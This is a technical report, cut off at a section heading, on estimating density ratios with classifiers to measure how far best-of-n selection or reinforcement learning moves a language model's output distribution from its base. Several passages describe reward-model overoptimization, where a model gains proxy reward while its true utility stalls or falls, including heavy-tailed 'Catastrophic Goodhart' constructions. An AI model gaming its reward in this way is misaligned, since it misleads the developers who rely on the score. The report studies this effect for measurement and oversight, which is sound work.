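# Estimating density ratios with classifiers to compare a selected distribution with its base

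## The base distribution, the selected distribution and the divergence between them

Density-ratio estimation with a classifier measures how far apart two probability distributions are when samples from both are available but their probabilities are not. An analyst trains a classifier to tell the two sets of samples apart, converts its predictions into ratios of probabilities, and averages those ratios into a single number, a divergence. This report applies the method to generative models, above all large language models. When a developer filters a model's outputs for a high score, or trains the model to produce high-scoring outputs, the method estimates how much the mix of outputs changes.

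The *base distribution*, written $q$, is the distribution of outputs before any selection. The *selected distribution*, $p$, is the distribution after selection or training for a high score. The simplest kind of selection, *best-of-n*, draws $n$ outputs from the base, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. The score usually comes from a reward model, a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Reinforcement learning instead uses the same scores to adjust the model's parameters step by step until its outputs score well. With a language model, both $p$ and $q$ depend on the prompt, so a single figure comparing them is an average over some set of prompts.

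### Density ratios and divergences

The *density ratio* $r(x) = p(x)/q(x)$ is the probability of an output $x$ after selection divided by its probability before. An output with $r(x) = 3$ is three times as common after selection, and one with $r(x) = 0.01$ is a hundredth as common. The ratio averages 1 over base outputs because $q$ cancels: $\sum_x q(x)\,p(x)/q(x) = \sum_x p(x) = 1$. Selection can therefore make some outputs more common only by making others rarer.

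The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, is the mean of the logarithm of this ratio over selected outputs:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\ln r(x)\right]$$

KL is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms; one nat is about 1.443 bits. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, positive otherwise, and has no upper bound. It is infinite if $p$ can produce any output that $q$ cannot, which never happens under best-of-n because every selected output came from the base. Swapping the arguments gives $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$, which averages over base outputs and generally has a different value.

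KL is one of the *f-divergences*, which average $f(r(x))$ over base outputs for some convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$. The choice $f(t) = t\ln t$ gives KL, because weighting $\ln r$ by $r$ turns an average under $q$ into an average under $p$. The choice $f(t) = (t-1)^2$ gives the chi-squared divergence. No f-divergence can be negative, because the average ratio under $q$ is 1 and convexity makes the average of $f(r)$ at least $f(1) = 0$.

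*Total variation* (TV), from $f(t) = \tfrac12|t-1|$, has the most concrete meaning of these divergences. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that $p$ and $q$ assign to any one event. If TV is 0.3, some property of the outputs changed in frequency by 30 percentage points, and none changed by more. TV cannot exceed 1, so it hardly changes once the two distributions barely overlap, while KL can keep growing.

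Passing samples from $p$ and $q$ through the same function cannot increase an f-divergence between them, a result called the *data-processing inequality*. It holds because a function that merges several outputs into one replaces their separate ratios with an average ratio, and $f$ of an average is at most the average of $f$.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training language models to solve mathematics problems, applies the inequality to about the crudest function there is, a verifier that marks each solution right or wrong. Suppose the base solves a problem with probability $\alpha$ and the trained model solves it with a higher probability $\eta$. Then the KL divergence between the two full distributions of solutions is at least

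$$\eta\ln\frac{\eta}{\alpha} + (1-\eta)\ln\frac{1-\eta}{1-\alpha}.$$

Going from 10% correct to 90% correct therefore requires a divergence of at least 1.76 nats, whatever the training method. The true divergence could be much larger, because marking answers only as right or wrong misses changes in style, length or method of proof.

### Best-of-16, worked through

A measuring method needs to be tested on a case where the answer is already known. Best-of-16 with no tied scores is one such case, and we return to it throughout.

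Give each output a rank $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the fraction of base outputs that score below it. With no ties, the rank of a random base output is uniform: its density is 1 everywhere on the interval. Now draw 16 outputs and keep the best. Its rank is below $u$ only if all 16 ranks are below $u$, which has probability $u^{16}$. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's rank, $16u^{15}$, and dividing by the base density of 1 gives the density ratio:

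$$r(u) = 16u^{15}$$

Best-of-16 selects an output only by its score, so the ratio for the whole output is the ratio for its rank. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, give the same result for general $n$, where the best-of-$n$ density is the base density multiplied by $n$ and by the rank to the power $n-1$.

Selection makes the very best outputs 16 times more likely and those at the 90th percentile 3.3 times more likely. The ratio falls to 1 at $u \approx 0.83$, and all outputs below that point become less likely. A median output becomes about 2,000 times rarer.

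For the KL divergence, take the logarithm and average it over selected outputs:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) = \ln 16 + 15\int_0^1 16u^{15}\ln u\,du$$

Integration by parts reduces the integral to $-\int_0^1 u^{15}du = -1/16$. So

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) = \ln 16 - \tfrac{15}{16} = 1.835 \text{ nats},$$

or 2.65 bits. The other divergences of this example also have closed forms. For general $n$ the same steps give $\ln n - (n-1)/n$.

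OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post on the mathematics of best-of-n, explains KL figures by comparing them with drawing from the base until an output lands in a chosen subset. The KL divergence of the result is minus the log of the subset's probability under the base. Best-of-16 has about the same KL divergence as accepting only the top 16% of the base's outputs. (That the two numbers match is a coincidence.) Best-of-n moves a distribution slowly, because KL grows with the logarithm of $n$. Reaching 10 nats takes an $n$ of around 60,000.

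### Why the formula is only an upper bound

For several years researchers treated $\ln n - (n-1)/n$ as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n from its base. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that the formula is not exact in general. Their counterexample is a model with two possible outputs, each with probability one half, one of which scores higher than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all $n$ draws produce it, so that output's probability is $2^{-n}$. However large $n$ gets, the better output's probability can at most double, so the KL divergence never exceeds $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats, whereas the formula gives 1.835 nats at $n = 16$.

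The formula can overstate the divergence when the same output can be drawn more than once. A discrete output has positive probability, so it occupies an interval of ranks from $a$ to $b$, with width $b-a$ equal to its base probability. Best-of-n selects it with probability $b^n - a^n$. The formula counts the tilt towards higher ranks within that interval as part of the divergence, even though every rank in the interval corresponds to the same output. Beirami and colleagues prove, interval by interval, that the true divergence never exceeds the formula's value.

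Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gets the same bound from the data-processing inequality by writing the scores as a function of continuous random variables for which the formula is exact. Equality holds when scores vary continuously and each output has its own score. The "no ties" condition in the running example ensures this, because two copies of the same output would tie.

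The gap between the formula and the true divergence depends on how often the base repeats an output. Beirami and colleagues show that the gap is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the base probability of the most likely output. For best-of-16, this bound is $480\delta$. If no output has a base probability above one in a million, the formula is off by less than 0.0005 nats, and for a paragraph of free text the error is probably negligible. The error can be larger for short factual answers. In a test with Gemma 9B, an open Google model, the formula was well above the true divergence for the prompt "What is the capital of France?", even at $n$ of about 20.

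### KL as a measure of optimisation

People compute these numbers to measure how much someone has optimized for a score. A reward model is an imperfect stand-in for what its makers want, so it is subject to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. OpenAI's post calls the KL divergence from the base a measure of "how much optimization we have done".

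Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this experimentally in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its preferences, then optimised against the proxies. As KL from the initial model grew, the gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the formula $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ fitted the curve, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the proxy. Under this formula, the gold score returns to its starting value at four times the KL at which it peaks. They chose the formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results of a run up to $n = 60{,}000$, about 10 nats.

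Mroueh proves that if base scores have tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, no method can raise the mean score by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. For Gaussian scores, this bound allows best-of-16 a gain of 1.92 standard deviations, close to its actual average gain of 1.77.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) treat KL divergence as a budget $K$ for "optimization effort" and ask how large it should be when the proxy reward is learned from only $M$ comparisons between answers. In their model, the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\ln M, K)}$. Once $K$ exceeds $\ln M$, further optimisation brings no further gain and risks over-optimising against the proxy.

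They tested the dependence on $M$ with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, up to 300,000 comparisons, and best-of-N with $N$ up to 8,192, a divergence of about 8 nats by the formula. The fit had an $R^2$ of about 0.95 or more in every setting, though for the smallest proxy the logarithm of $M$ did about as well as its square root.

### What a small divergence leaves open

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same amount of optimisation or over-optimisation, and they advise against using KL to compare different methods. Some changes to a model raise KL even though they are unrelated to the reward. Small, targeted changes can also alter behaviour a lot while adding little KL. For example, suppose a model emits one particular output 1% of the time, where the base had a one-in-a-billion chance of emitting it, and is otherwise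 unchanged. The KL divergence is 0.15 nats, less than a tenth of what best-of-16 produces.

Models with the same KL can behave very differently. In experiments by Gui and colleagues, large changes in response length did not show up in the estimated KL. This may be partly because KL between distributions over long texts is hard to estimate from a finite sample. They add that a model trained with an explicit penalty on estimated KL can end up exploiting the errors in the estimate.

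Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give the sharpest version of the objection. They split the reward into true utility plus an error, and show that what a limit on KL guarantees depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly very large values become improbable. If the tail is heavy (it falls more slowly than any exponential), the limit guarantees nothing about utility. For any target reward and any KL budget, however small, some model reaches the target within the budget while its utility stays about the same as the base's.

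The construction is short. Pick a high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of rewards above $t$ to $c/t$. The mean reward rises by roughly $c$ or more. The cost in KL is about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{q_t},$$

where $q_t$ is the base's probability of exceeding $t$. With a heavy tail, $\ln(1/q_t)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises.

For example, suppose base rewards exceed $t$ with probability $q_t = 1/t^2$ for every $t \ge 1$, so their mean is 2. If the selected distribution gives one output in 100,000 a reward above a million, the mean rises to about 22, but the KL divergence from the base is 0.00015 nats. If the tail is exponential instead, $\ln(1/q_t)$ grows in proportion to $t$, so the KL divergence needed for a given increase in mean reward does not vanish as $t$ grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that for light tails like this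 one, bounding the KL divergence also bounds the mean reward.

A small KL still limits how much any event's probability can change. By Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, a KL of 0.00015 nats allows a change of at most 0.9 percentage points. But it doesn't limit how bad a rare event is, which may be what matters for harm.

The evidence so far leans against heavy-tailed errors in real reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found reward distributions that looked light-tailed on the whole. They also searched for adversarial token sequences with extreme rewards. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have added 13.35 nats of divergence for a reward gain of only about 0.026. They expect that future reward models may have heavier-tailed errors, which their experiments could not test.

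### When log-probabilities are enough

An analyst who can run both models can estimate the KL divergence without a classifier. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it, and the log-probability of a whole output is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The analyst draws outputs from $p$, computes $\ln p(x) - \ln q(x)$ for each, and takes the mean. This estimate is unbiased if the log-probabilities account for how the outputs were sampled, including temperature and truncation.

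In the running example of best-of-16, $\ln r(u)$ has a standard deviation of 15/16 across selected outputs, so averaging it over 1,000 of them estimates the 1.835 nats with a standard error of 0.03. Researchers have since found less noisy ways to use the same log-probabilities, but some version of this average is still the estimator to use when both sets of log-probabilities are available.

The two densities are often unavailable. A company may offer its model through an interface that returns only text, or the selection may include steps that outsiders can't reconstruct, such as a moderation filter, a reranker with an undisclosed $n$, or an editor who picks the answer she likes. Best-of-n is a mild case of this. For $n = 16$, the density ratio is $16u^{15}$, where $u$ is the fraction of base outputs that score below the given output. The base model's log-probabilities don't determine $u$,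 so calculating the ratio requires information about the scores as well as the value of $n$. Someone who has the reward model can estimate $u$ by scoring a batch of base outputs.

Other systems have no usable density. A generative adversarial network makes an image by passing random noise through a neural network, and in general nobody can compute the probability of that image. A language-model agent that drafts, searches and revises before answering poses a similar problem, because the probability of its final text is a sum over every path that could have led to it. In all these cases, the analyst has one set of samples from $p$ and another from $q$.

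## How a classifier's output becomes a density ratio

With only samples from $p$ and $q$, an analyst can estimate the density ratio in four steps:

1. Label every selected output 1 and every base output 0.
2. Set some samples aside. On the rest, train a classifier $D(x)$ to output the probability that $x$ has label 1.
3. For each output set aside, compute the odds, $D(x)/(1-D(x))$.
4. Multiply the odds by the number of base samples in the training set and divide by the number of selected ones.

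Converting the classifier's output gives an estimate of the density ratio, written $\hat r(x)$. Training minimises the *cross-entropy* loss, which for each sample is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. A selected output adds 0.11 to the loss when $D = 0.9$ and 4.6 when $D = 0.01$.

For a language model, the classifier takes the prompt and the output together, and the selected and base sets need the same mix of prompts. Otherwise the classifier partly learns which prompts are more common in each set, and the estimated ratio mixes that difference with the effect of selection.

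### Why the odds recover the ratio

Let $\pi$ be the fraction of training samples that come from $p$. With unlimited data, the average cross-entropy of a classifier is

$$L(D) = -\sum_x \Big[\pi\,p(x)\ln D(x) + (1-\pi)\,q(x)\ln\big(1-D(x)\big)\Big]$$

A flexible enough classifier can take any value at each $x$ independently of the others, so minimising the sum means minimising each term on its own. The derivative of one term with respect to $D$ is

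$$-\frac{\pi p(x)}{D} + \frac{(1-\pi)q(x)}{1-D}$$

and it is zero at

$$D^*(x) = \frac{\pi p(x)}{\pi p(x) + (1-\pi)q(x)}$$

The second derivative is positive, so this is the minimum. With equal numbers of samples from each side, it simplifies to $D^* = p/(p+q)$.

Bayes' rule gives the same expression for the probability that $x$ came from $p$, when a fraction $\pi$ of all samples do. Dividing $D^*$ by $1-D^*$ cancels the denominator and leaves

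$$\frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,r(x), \qquad\text{so}\qquad r(x) = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)}$$

The factor $(1-\pi)/\pi$ is the class-size correction of step 4. With balanced classes it equals 1, and $r = D^*/(1-D^*)$.

The analyst never models $p$ or $q$ separately. This helps when the two distributions are similar, because the features they share largely cancel in the ratio, and what remains can be smoother and easier to learn than either density. *Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (Coelho Lopes de Sá and Sandesara, 2026), a paper on particle-physics data, makes this point. The same should hold for text. A classifier that compares a model's outputs before and after selection doesn't have to learn English grammar if both sets are equally grammatical.

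Most neural classifiers compute an unbounded number first, the *logit*, and then squash it into a probability with the function $1/(1+e^{-h})$. The logit $h$ is the logarithm of the odds, so at the optimum

$$h^*(x) = \ln r(x) + \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

With balanced classes, the logit is $\ln r(x)$, the quantity that the KL divergence averages. The logit is also numerically safer than the probability. In single precision, a probability with a logit above about 17 rounds to 1, and computing the odds then means dividing by zero.

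### The classifier for best-of-16

In the running example the ratio at rank $u$ is $16u^{15}$. With balanced classes, the optimal classifier gives these values:

| Rank $u$ | Ratio $r$ | $D^*$ | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.941 | 2.77 |
| 0.9 | 3.29 | 0.767 | 1.19 |
| 0.83 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.076 | 0.071 | −2.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | −7.62 |

At the very top rank, $D^*$ is only 16/17, because the pool contains one base output for every 16 selected outputs there. More training does not move the correct value closer to 1. At the median rank, the probability $D^* = r/(1+r)$ is close to the ratio $r$ because $r$ is small.

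The logit here is $\ln 16 + 15\ln u$, which is linear in $\ln u$. Logistic regression on the single input $\ln u$ can therefore represent the ratio exactly, with intercept 2.77 and slope 15, and an analyst who did not know $n$ could find it by adding one to the slope. If the input is $u$ instead, logistic regression can't fit the ratio exactly with any amount of data.

Best-of-n tends to produce unbalanced classes, because each winner requires $n$ draws. Suppose an analyst trains the classifier on 1,000 logged winners and 16,000 base outputs. The optimal classifier then outputs 0.5 at the top rank. If the analyst forgets step 4, every ratio is 16 times too small. This lowers the average of $\ln\hat r$ by 2.77 nats, so the estimated KL divergence is −0.94 instead of the true 1.835. The analyst can detect this mistake because a KL divergence can't be negative.

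A less obvious mistake is to use the 15 rejected draws as the base sample, which has to be an unfiltered sample from $q$. The rejected draws have density $\tfrac{16}{15}(1-u^{15})$, which falls to zero at the top rank because selection has removed the best draws. The winners' KL divergence from the rejected draws is 2.81 nats, about 1.5 times their divergence from the real base.

### Strictly proper losses

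Cross-entropy is one of many losses that lead to the right ratio. Let $\ell(1,s)$ be the cost of predicting probability $s$ when the label turns out to be 1, and $\ell(0,s)$ the cost when it turns out to be 0. If the true probability of label 1 is $\eta$, the expected cost is

$$\eta\,\ell(1,s) + (1-\eta)\,\ell(0,s)$$

A loss is *strictly proper* if, for every $\eta$, $s=\eta$ is the only prediction that minimises the expected loss. Squared error on the probability is strictly proper because its expected loss, $\eta(1-s)^2+(1-\eta)s^2$, has derivative $2(s-\eta)$. Absolute error is not, because its expected loss, $\eta(1-s)+(1-\eta)s$, is linear in $s$, so the best prediction is 0 or 1, whichever is nearer to $\eta$. A classifier trained with absolute error would show which outputs selection makes more common, but not by how much.

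With unlimited data and a flexible classifier, every strictly proper loss gives the same $D^*$ and the same ratio. Real classifiers miss the optimum, though, and taking the odds can magnify a small error. Raising $D$ by 0.02 at the top rank of the running example turns a ratio of 16 into 25, while the same error at $D=0.5$ turns a ratio of 1 into only 1.08.

Menon and Ong (2016), in *Linking losses for density ratio and class-probability estimation*, proved that training still controls the error in the ratio. Their result uses a *Bregman divergence*, which for a convex function $\phi$ is

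$$B_\phi(a,b) = \phi(a) - \phi(b) - \phi'(b)(a-b)$$

This is the gap at $a$ between $\phi$ and the tangent line drawn at $b$. It is zero when $a=b$ and never negative, and $\phi(t)=t^2$ gives the ordinary squared difference. For balanced classes and essentially any strictly proper loss (a certain second derivative has to exist),

$$L(\hat D) - L(D^*) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\big[B_\phi\big(r(x),\hat r(x)\big)\big]$$

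The left side is the classifier's loss minus the lowest possible loss. The right side measures how far the estimated ratios are from the true ones. Each loss has its own $\phi$; for cross-entropy it is $t\ln t-(1+t)\ln(1+t)$. Lowering the loss therefore lowers this error, even if the classifier never reaches the optimum.

The proof starts from the older result that the excess loss is a Bregman divergence between the true and predicted probabilities, averaged over the pooled samples. An average under $p$ equals an average under $q$ with weights $r(x)$, so the pooled average becomes an average under $q$ with weights $(1+r(x))/2$. Menon and Ong then showed that substituting $D=r/(1+r)$ removes the factor $1+r$ and gives another Bregman divergence, between the true and predicted ratios.

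### Which ratios a loss fits best

The choice of loss matters when the classifier can't represent the true ratio or has too little data to find it. For a small error, $B_\phi(r,\hat r)$ is about $\tfrac12\phi''(r)(\hat r-r)^2$, so the second derivative $\phi''$ determines how heavily the loss weights an error at each value of the ratio. Zellinger (2024), in *Binary Losses for Density Ratio Estimation*, compares losses by this weight. It is $1/(r(1+r))$ for cross-entropy and 1 everywhere for least-squares fitting, which penalises squared error in the ratio rather than in the probability. Cross-entropy therefore penalises an error of 0.1 in the ratio about 136 times as much at a ratio of 1 as at a ratio of 16, while least squares penalises it equally at both.

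To see the effect, suppose an analyst fits best-of-16 with a curve of the wrong shape, $\hat r(u)=b\,u^7$. This is the shape for best-of-8, with the scale $b$ left free. With unlimited data, cross-entropy picks $b\approx 5.7$ and least squares picks $b\approx 10.4$:

| Rank $u$ | True ratio | Cross-entropy fit | Least-squares fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 5.7 | 10.4 |
| 0.9 | 3.29 | 2.7 | 5.0 |
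| 0.8 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Cross-entropy gives estimates closer to the true ratio than least squares does for ranks below about the 92nd percentile, where the true ratio is under 4.4. Above that, least squares is closer. Cross-entropy's lower accuracy at high ratios is a problem for measuring selection, because half of all best-of-16 winners have ratios above 8. But KL depends on the logarithm of the ratio, so relative errors matter more than absolute ones, and cross-entropy penalizes relative errors less unevenly. It penalizes a 10% error on a selected output with ratio 16 about an eighth as much as the same relative error on one with ratio 1.

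Zellinger also works in the opposite direction to Menon and Ong. He starts with the error measure $B_\phi$ that an analyst wants to minimise and the function that turns the classifier's raw output into a ratio, then derives the only form of strictly proper loss that minimises that error. This lets him design losses that prioritise accuracy on large ratios, such as one with weight $e^{2r}$.

He tested that loss on 484 tasks that use estimated ratios as weights to choose settings for models that must work on a new kind of data. It was among the best methods in 56% of the tasks, compared with 23% for kernel least squares and 13% for logistic regression. The gains in accuracy were small. On Amazon product reviews, one selection method averaged 78.9% accuracy with the new loss and 77.4% with logistic regression. With the other selection method, the gap was 0.3 points.

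The weight $e^{2r}$ looks too extreme for measuring selection. It is about $8\times10^{13}$ at the top rank of best-of-16, compared with about 1 at the median, so a few top-ranked samples would probably determine the whole fit. Zellinger describes the number of samples needed for losses with such weights as an open problem. It seems better to first try a more flexible classifier trained with cross-entropy, because the choice of loss matters less as the fit improves.

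### Where the method comes from

Statisticians were using logistic regression to estimate density ratios well before the current generative models. Menon and Ong cite work by Qin in 1998 and by Cheng and Chu in 2004 that assumed a known form for the ratio. In the simplest such model the log-ratio is linear in some chosen features $g(x)$,

$$\ln r(x) = a + b\cdot g(x)$$

and logistic regression estimates $a$ and $b$. This is the model that fits best-of-16 exactly when $g(x)=\ln u$. Bickel and colleagues later used logistic regression for *covariate shift*, where the inputs a model will face are distributed differently from its training inputs. Weighting each training example by its density ratio makes the training set resemble the new inputs.

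*Noise-contrastive estimation* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2010) uses the same classification problem to fit probability models. Many models give the probability of $x$ only up to a constant, because computing the constant would require a sum over every possible output. Maximum likelihood can't fit that constant as a free parameter, because raising the constant always raises the likelihood. Gutmann and Hyvärinen instead generated artificial noise from a known distribution $q$ and trained a logistic classifier to separate it from the real data.

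With $\nu$ noise samples for each data sample, the loss in the notation of Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes (2022), in *Statistical applications of contrastive learning*, becomes, for large samples,

$$J(h) = \mathbb{E}_{p}\ln\!\big(1+\nu e^{-h(x)}\big) + \nu\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\ln\!\big(1+\tfrac1\nu e^{h(x)}\big)$$

The minimum is at $h=\ln p-\ln q$ for any $\nu$, because the loss already corrects for class sizes. Since $q$ is known, adding $\ln q$ to $h$ gives the log-density of the data, including its normalizing constant. An analyst measuring selection needs only the ratio, so they can skip this step and don't need to know the density of the base. As the amount of noise relative to data, $\nu$, grows, the original method's precision approaches that of maximum likelihood.

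Generative adversarial networks also contain this classifier, called the *discriminator*. *Generative Adversarial Nets from a Density Ratio Estimation Perspective* (Uehara et al., 2016) shows that training the discriminator amounts to estimating a density ratio between real and generated images. f-GAN, a later variant of these networks, extends the idea to other f-divergences.

### Fitting the ratio directly

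Another line of work skips the classifier and fits $\hat r$ itself. The obvious way to get a ratio, estimating each density with a smoothed histogram and dividing, breaks down when outputs have many dimensions. Sugiyama and colleagues proposed the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure, or KLIEP, in 2008. It maximises the mean log-ratio over selected outputs, subject to the ratio averaging 1 over base outputs:

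$$\max_{\hat r}\ \mathbb{E}_{p}[\ln \hat r(x)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{q}[\hat r(x)]=1$$

Without the constraint, the objective could grow forever by scaling $\hat r$ up.

In 2009 Kanamori and colleagues introduced least-squares importance fitting. It minimises the mean squared error of the ratio under $q$, which at first looks impossible because the true ratio is unknown. Expanding the square solves the problem. The cross term $\mathbb{E}_q[r\hat r]$ equals $\mathbb{E}_p[\hat r]$, and the term in $r^2$ doesn't depend on the estimate, so what remains is

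$$\min_{\hat r}\ \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{q}[\hat r(x)^2] - \mathbb{E}_{p}[\hat r(x)]$$

We can estimate both averages from samples. If $\hat r$ is a weighted sum of fixed features, the best weights solve a system of linear equations, so finding them requires no iterative training.

Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori showed in 2012 that many of these methods minimise a Bregman divergence to the true ratio. Uehara and colleagues write the general objective, after dropping the terms that don't involve $\hat r$, as

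$$\min_{\hat r}\ \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\phi'(\hat r)\,\hat r-\phi(\hat r)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[\phi'(\hat r)\big]$$

Setting $\phi(t)=\tfrac12(t-1)^2$ gives least-squares fitting, and setting $\phi(t)=t\ln t-t$ gives KLIEP with its constraint replaced by a penalty. The $\phi$ for cross-entropy gives the ordinary classifier loss.

Fitting a ratio "directly" is closer to classification than it first appears. Menon and Ong prove that the KLIEP and least-squares losses are strictly proper losses for a classifier whose predicted probability is $\hat r/(1+\hat r)$. The choice between the methods therefore affects how errors at different ratios are weighted and how easy training will be. Neural-network libraries are built around cross-entropy, which is a decent practical reason to start with it.

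Stronger assumptions also give guarantees for finite samples. *Adaptive Learning of Density Ratios in RKHS* (Zellinger, Kindermann and Pereverzyev, 2023) studies kernel models, which build a function out of similarities between samples. If the model class contains the best classifier and that classifier is smooth enough, the Bregman error falls faster than 1/√n but slower than 1/n, where n is the total sample size. The bound doesn't cover model classes that exclude the true ratio, as with the best-of-8 curve above.

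### Checking that the ratio averages to 1

The true ratio averages exactly 1 over base outputs, so $\hat r$ can be checked by averaging it over base outputs that the classifier did not train on. This catches errors in overall scale, such as forgetting the class-size correction, which gives an average near 1/16 in the example with 1,000 winners and 16,000 base outputs. The two poorly shaped fits to best-of-16 also fail this check, with averages of 0.72 for cross-entropy and 1.30 for least squares.

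Minimising cross-entropy doesn't enforce the condition by itself. If the classifier has a free intercept, training makes the average predicted probability over the pooled samples match the fraction that came from $p$, which is a different requirement. KLIEP does enforce the condition on its training samples, so for KLIEP the check can only reveal a failure to generalise.

The check is noisy when some ratios are large. For best-of-16, the ratio has a standard deviation of 2.7 across base outputs, so the average over 1,000 of them has a standard error of 0.085, and an average of 0.9 instead of 1 could easily be sampling error. For best-of-1,000, the standard error with the same number of samples is 0.7, so even a perfect classifier could give an average of 0.4.

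Passing this check is weak evidence that the ratios are right. A classifier that has learned nothing and predicts 0.5 everywhere gives $\hat r=1$ for every output and passes exactly. The ratio $\hat r(u)=8u^7$, which is correct for best-of-8, also passes when the real selection was best-of-16. At the top rank it is half the correct value, and its logarithm averages 1.64 nats over selected outputs instead of 1.835. Coelho Lopes de Sá and Sandesara divide their ratios by the average so that the condition holds exactly, but they warn that this "does not repair local classifier bias". They also check calibration (whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies) and compare reweighted reference samples with real target samples.

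That last comparison generalises the check. For any measurable property $g(x)$ of an output, the true ratio satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[r(x)\,g(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{p}[g(x)]$$

and setting $g=1$ recovers the average of 1. If $g$ is the length of an answer, base answers weighted by $\hat r$ should have the same mean length as selected ones. In the best-of-8 mistake, the reweighted base has a mean rank of 0.889 where the real winners have 0.941, so testing the rank exposes an error that the plain average misses. The analyst has to think of the property first, though, and a ratio can match on length and score and still be wrong about something nobody measured.

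## From density ratios to f-divergences

An analyst can substitute an estimated ratio $\hat r$ directly into the formula for a divergence. For KL, this means averaging $\ln \hat r(x)$ over selected outputs. This *plug-in estimate* is correct if $\hat r$ is correct, but errors in $\hat r$ can make it too high or too low, and the analyst can't tell which from the estimate alone.

The same ratio can also give a lower bound on the divergence. *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization* (Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, 2008) bases its estimator on an expression that, with exact averages, never exceeds the true divergence, however inaccurate the ratio is. An analyst who reports this value can claim that selection moved the distribution by at least that much.

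### A lower bound from tangent lines

An f-divergence averages $f(r(x))$ over base outputs, and $f$ is convex, so its curve lies on or above every one of its tangent lines. Take the tangent with slope $s$. It has the form $st - c$ for some number $c$, and the *convex conjugate* of $f$, written $f^*(s)$, is that $c$. Formally,

$$f^*(s) = \sup_t\,\{st - f(t)\}$$

Here $\sup$ means the largest value, or the limit if no $t$ reaches it. The line $st$ through the origin may rise above the curve in places. Its greatest height above the curve is $f^*(s)$, so lowering the line by that amount makes it just touch the curve.

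For KL, $f(t) = t\ln t$. The derivative of $st - t\ln t$ with respect to $t$ is $s - \ln t - 1$, which is zero at $t = e^{s-1}$, and substituting this value gives $f^*(s) = e^{s-1}$. The tangent at $t=2$ has slope $s = 1+\ln 2 \approx 1.69$ and $f^*(s) = 2$, so its equation is $y = 1.69t - 2$. It touches the curve at $t=2$, where both equal 1.39, and lies below it at $t=1$, where the tangent is at −0.31 and the curve is at 0.

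Because the curve is never below a tangent, $f(t) \ge st - f^*(s)$ for every $t$ and $s$. Now pick a slope for each output separately, calling it $T(x)$, and set $t = r(x)$:

$$f(r(x)) \ge T(x)\,r(x) - f^*(T(x))$$

Averaging both sides over base outputs turns the left side into the divergence. On the right, $\mathbb{E}_q[T\,r] = \mathbb{E}_p[T]$ as before, so

$$D_f(p\|q) \ge \mathbb{E}_{p}[T(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{q}[f^*(T(x))]$$

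The right side no longer contains the unknown ratio. It depends only on an average over selected outputs and an average over base outputs, and we can estimate both from samples. The function $T$ is called the *critic*. The two sides are equal when $T(x) = f'(r(x))$, because each tangent then touches the curve at the true ratio.

If the analyst has only an estimate $\hat r$ of the ratio and uses $T = f'(\hat r)$, the bound falls short of the f-divergence by exactly $\mathbb{E}_q[B_f(r,\hat r)]$, the Bregman divergence used earlier to measure the error of a ratio estimate. The bound is the general objective for fitting a ratio directly, with its sign reversed, so raising the bound reduces this error.

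For KL, substituting $T = 1 + \ln\hat r$ gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\|q) \ge 1 + \mathbb{E}_p[\ln\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_q[\hat r]$$

This is the plug-in estimate plus a correction, $1 - \mathbb{E}_q[\hat r]$, for ratios that do not average 1 over the base. Kato, Imaizumi and Minami (2022), in *Unified Perspective on Probability Divergence via Maximum Likelihood Density Ratio Estimation*, derive the same objective by fitting the ratio by maximum likelihood. The term $\mathbb{E}_q[\hat r]$ serves the same purpose as the constraint in KLIEP. Multiplying $\hat r$ by a constant $c$ changes the objective by $\ln c - (c-1)\,\mathbb{E}_q[\hat r]$, which is largest when the rescaled ratio averages exactly 1.

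### Critics for five divergences

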